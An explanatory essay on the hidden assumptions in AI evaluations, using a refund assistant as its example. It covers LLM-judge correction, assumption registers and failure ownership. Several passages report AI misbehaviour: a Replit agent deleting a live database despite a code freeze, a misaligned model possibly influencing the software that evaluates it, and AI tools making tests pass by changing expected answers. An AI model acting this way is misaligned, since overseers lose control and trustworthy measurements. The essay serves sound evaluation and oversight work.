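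### The 2026 test of voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on questions that voters ask, using wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

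According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Companies use this interface to connect their software to the model, while most of the public uses Claude's website or app. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Its published summary gives one error rate for Claude on voting questions and does not mention the interface, so a reader would naturally assume the rate describes what voters see.

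AI companies had raised the same objection in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman called the findings of an election test "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror what people experience with a chatbot. The objection had some merit. In Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, journalists who had tested through developer interfaces repeated a handful of questions on the public versions. There, Meta AI and Google's Gemini consistently gave stock answers that were not very informative but not inaccurate.

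The 2026 evidence is less favourable to the companies. Anthropic had run its own test with more than 600 midterm questions, and found that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. Even if every answer given without a search had been wrong, the error rate from those answers would be at most 8%, far below one in three. So either many of the nonprofit's questions reached Claude without web search, or Claude searched and still answered wrongly. It's impossible to tell which from Anthropic's figures, because Anthropic reported how often its models searched, not how often they were correct, and the two tests used different questions. The dispute could be settled by sending the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both error rates.

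Anthropic's defence should worry the refund team, however, because the shop's assistant uses a developer interface, as do most products that companies build on someone else's model. If the supplier adds some safeguards only to its own website, a good test result on the website would mislead the shop. A test report should therefore name the interface tested and explain why it matches the one the organisation's customers will use.

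### When a model repairs its own tests

Teams increasingly ask AI to write and repair their tests and analyse the results. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the software meant to measure it. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, given its other findings about the model's alignment, but it advised teams to think carefully about which parts of their testing they hand to automation they can't fully inspect.

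Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the practice, since outsiders could not have discovered it from the test scores. However, the reassurance is only as strong as the other findings. If the same model had also helped to repair the software that produced those findings, an error or a manipulation could have affected both them and the test scores.

Most teams are also more likely to overlook a bad fix than to face sabotage. Suppose a test of the refund assistant fails and a developer asks an AI tool to fix it. The tool can correct a real fault in the test or change the expected answer to match what the assistant did, and either change makes the test pass. A developer with an hour left before release may not read the change closely enough to tell which one the tool made.

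The problem gets worse when one model does several jobs. If the same supplier's model runs the assistant, grades its replies and writes its test cases, a misreading of the returns policy could appear in all three, and the results would agree. For a similar reason, US bank supervisors worry about models that share assumptions. Aircraft makers have dealt with this problem by using different suppliers. MITRE quotes a description of Boeing aircraft with three independent flight computers, each containing three processors made by different companies. It would help if the shop graded replies with another supplier's model, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

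### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The errors of a judge are easier to deal with than most tool-driven assumptions because a team can measure them and adjust the result. Two numbers describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of misleading replies that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound replies that it correctly leaves alone. A judge therefore flags

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

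The first part is the misleading replies it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

At the shop, the judge flagged 4% of replies as misleading. If its specificity is 0.99 and its sensitivity is 0.70, the true rate of misleading replies is 0.03 / 0.69, or about 4.3%. In 1,000 replies, about 43 would be misleading, and the judge would flag 30 of them. It would also flag about 10 of the 957 sound replies by mistake, for a total of 40, or 4%. If its sensitivity is 0.50 instead, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.49, or about 6.1%.

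Specificity matters even more here, because nearly all the replies are sound. If sensitivity were 0.70 and specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.99, the true rate would be only 1.5%. At a specificity of 0.96, the true rate would be zero, because false alarms would account for every flag.

The formula comes from a 1978 method for correcting the results of medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows how misleading an uncorrected score can be. In its example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of incorrect ones. With this judge, a model that is right 30% of the time would score 48%, and a model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The gap between the two models would shrink from 60 points to 36.

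To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade some of the replies the judge graded. If a clerk checks only the replies that the judge flagged, the results show how many flags were false alarms but not how many misleading replies the judge missed. A random sample of 200 replies would include only about nine misleading ones, which is too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

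The shop's team instead collects 100 replies that clerks have confirmed as misleading, some from old complaints and some from earlier versions of the assistant, and 400 confirmed as sound. The judge flags 70 of the misleading replies and 4 of the sound ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity 0.99. A fifth of this sample is misleading, much more than the real share, but the correction still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in this sample as in real use. That condition would fail if the old complaints contained only blatant errors, which are easier to catch.

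Lee, Zeng and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For 80 flags in 2,000 replies, it runs from about 2.2% to 6.3%. The shop therefore can't conclude that the assistant is within its 5% limit, even though the judge's figure of 4% and the corrected estimate of 4.3% are both below it. More than half of the variance comes from the 400 sound replies, so having clerks grade more of those would narrow the interval most. The researchers recommend starting with a small pilot sample to learn which kind of reply to add.

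Automation gains the shop little in this first test. If a clerk had read 500 random replies and found 22 misleading ones, the interval would have been about 2.9% to 6.6%, slightly narrower than the judge's. That would have cost about $830, roughly the same as checking 500 replies to test the judge. The judge saves money when the team uses it repeatedly. Paying a clerk to read 500 replies for each of 26 releases would cost about $21,700 a year, whereas checking the judge four times a year would cost about $3,300.

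The judge's accuracy can also differ between versions of the assistant, which makes them harder to compare. Suppose the judge flags 4% of the old version's replies and 3.5% of the new one's, so the new version looks better. But the new version writes more fluently, and the judge catches only 50% of its misleading replies, compared with 70% of the old version's. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates are 4.3% for the old version and 5.1% for the new one, so the team would be replacing the better version with the worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the result when two models are nearly equal. It recommends that teams publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and justify any decision to use one human-checked sample for both models.

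The human-checked sample, like a test set, also becomes less reliable when a team reuses it too often. If the developers keep rewording the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the clerks' on those 500 replies, they will overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

### An assumption register for the refund assistant

An assumption register lists the assumptions behind a risk judgement, with the source, check and owner of each. The shop's team writes one for the release file on 16 November. The team leaves out the risk that the supplier changes the model because the risk register already covers it.

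| Tool | Assumption | Effect if it is wrong | Check | Owner | Tell the risk manager when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight test software | Leaving out runs that time out does not change the result | The slow runs may be the hard ones; if 13 were missing and all wrong, the error rate would be 2.1% instead of 0.8% | Count the missing runs every morning | Lead engineer | More than 12 of 1,000 runs are missing |
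| Automated judge | It catches at least 61% of misleading replies | More than 5% of replies are misleading even though the judge flags only 4% | Clerks grade 100 misleading and 400 sound replies every quarter, and whenever the judge's model changes | Head of customer service | The corrected interval extends above 5% |
| Test connection | Customers explain everything in one message, as the test cases do | The assistant decides before the customer has finished | A developer enters 100 cases in the website's chat window, split into short messages, before each release | Developer in charge of the release | Two or more cases go wrong only in the chat window |
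| AI coding tool | The answers it wrote for 40 new cases on gift returns follow the policy | The assistant passes by making the same mistakes as the tool | A clerk decides all 40 without seeing the answers, at a cost of about $70 | Lead engineer | The clerk and the tool disagree on two or more cases |

The team based most of the thresholds in the last column on the decision that the result supports. The assistant got 8 of 1,000 runs wrong, and the 2% limit allows 20, so 12 missing runs could not push the error rate over the limit, but 13 could. The 61% is the sensitivity at which a flagged rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of exactly 5%. With round numbers, the risk manager would receive unnecessary warnings or miss important ones.

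The second entry has already reached its threshold, because the interval extends to 6.3%. The operations director could try to show that the true rate is below 5%, but if it is 4.3%, this would require clerks to read about 3,800 random replies at a cost of $6,300. It would be cheaper to have the assistant quote the relevant paragraph of the returns policy instead of paraphrasing it. The one-line result the risk manager first received would not have led to either option.

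### Who can act on a warning

Iyer, an independent researcher, goes further than the shop's register and proposes that every part of an AI system where a failure could go unnoticed should have a named owner, a trigger that reveals the problem and someone with the authority to contain it. Her list covers the tools the AI uses, the order of its actions, the points where its output enters another team's software, the model version, and unannounced changes. For unannounced changes, she wants teams to use a detector instead of a change record, because these changes are never recorded.

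The shop's risk register lists owners and triggers but doesn't say who may act. If 200 test runs time out overnight, the lead engineer won't know until morning, and the operations director may be travelling. The team therefore adds a rule that any developer on duty may hand the assistant's decisions to staff without asking first. It also has to name someone to deal with mistakes already made, because restoring last week's version of the assistant doesn't help a customer who was wrongly refused yesterday. In Iyer's terms, the rollback is asymmetric because it restores the shop's side of the exchange but not the customer's.

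She is most concerned about output that one team's tool passes to another's. For example, the refund assistant might label each return as "damaged" or "unwanted", and the stock-ordering tool might stop ordering any kettle with 20 "damaged" labels. If the supplier's new model labels returns as "damaged" more freely, the shop will stop selling a good kettle even though both tools are working as designed. The refund team will see no errors in its decisions, the stock team will see labels in the usual format, and neither will be responsible for the problem unless someone has assigned it.

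Iyer tests the proposal on model teams defined in software, not on real ones. She gives each type of team up to two points for detecting a failure, two for containing it and two for having a clear owner to escalate it to. The median score was 4.5 out of 6 for teams that build conventional software and 3 for teams whose main product is an AI agent. The AI teams scored 2 or less in five scenarios, while the conventional teams never scored that low. When Iyer gave the AI teams owners for three neglected areas, all five low scores rose above 2.

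That last result is partly built into the method, because a scenario without a clear owner automatically gets no points for escalation. Iyer describes her findings as derived rather than observed, and shows that the main one disappears if AI teams already have clear owners for such scenarios. She offers public incidents and a panel of three engineering managers as evidence on whether they do. The managers recognised nearly all her scenarios. Two wanted the remedy for mismatches between teams but doubted that it would happen.

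In one of her incidents, which is close to the shop's business, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. A company is likely to be responsible for what its assistant promises, whatever owners its register lists.

Written limits on what an agent may do also have to work in practice. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database although the user had declared a code freeze. When Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers, eight raised the risk of agents breaking the policies set for them. One said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". The developers also lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked. A control that consists of an instruction to the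 model is therefore an assumption too, and it belongs in the register until someone has tested it or replaced it with code that the model cannot override.

### Will anyone read the register?

The shop's register has only four entries because the team left most settings out. A complete register would include the judge's wording, the way the software rounds percentages, the order of the test cases and dozens of other settings. Critics of registers predict that such a list would grow with every release and risk managers would soon sign it without reading. They would then be worse off than before, because a signature suggests that somebody has considered the assumptions.

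In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) describe work for the US defence department on language models that look up documents before answering. They found that long lists of hazards quickly became "overwhelming and repetitive" for programme managers and users, so they reduced the list to six critical scenarios, such as a poor answer that nobody detects, with questions to help each team judge how much the scenario matters. They do not report whether the shorter list led to better decisions.

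The same approach works for assumptions if the team reports only those that could change the decision. The team finds these by replacing each assumption with the worst plausible alternative and recalculating the result. Rounding an error rate of 0.83% to 0.8% doesn't affect whether it is below a limit of 2%, so the team can leave that assumption in the engineers' files. Assumptions about missing runs can push the result over the limit, so the team reports them to the risk manager.

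This filter has two weaknesses. The first is that assumptions that are harmless alone can matter together. If three settings could each hide half a percentage point of errors, none alone would take the assistant's error rate from 0.8% to 2%, but all three would take it to 2.3%. The team should also recalculate assuming several settings are wrong at once. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the filter depends on the developers, who decide what counts as plausible and can't filter an assumption they haven't noticed. The risk manager could partly check this by picking two settings from the engineers' files each quarter and asking what would happen if they were different.

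Nobody has measured how often tool-driven assumptions change real decisions, but companies with automated pipelines could do so from their own records. They could rerun the tests on past releases with a different judge or different test software, have people settle the cases where the results disagree, and count how many release decisions should have gone the other way. A short register would be enough if that were one decision in a hundred, but if it were one in ten, risk managers should not accept a result from a single tool.

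A second study could test whether a register helps. Researchers would give risk managers the same release file with no register, a short one or a full one. The file would contain a hidden tool fault serious enough to stop the release. If 20% of those without a register noticed the fault and 50% of those with a short one did, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. As in the experiment on written limits, other files should contain only harmless assumptions.

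The shop can begin with the 26 releases it makes in a year. But even if none of the 26 decisions changed, the true rate of wrong decisions could still be as high as one in nine.
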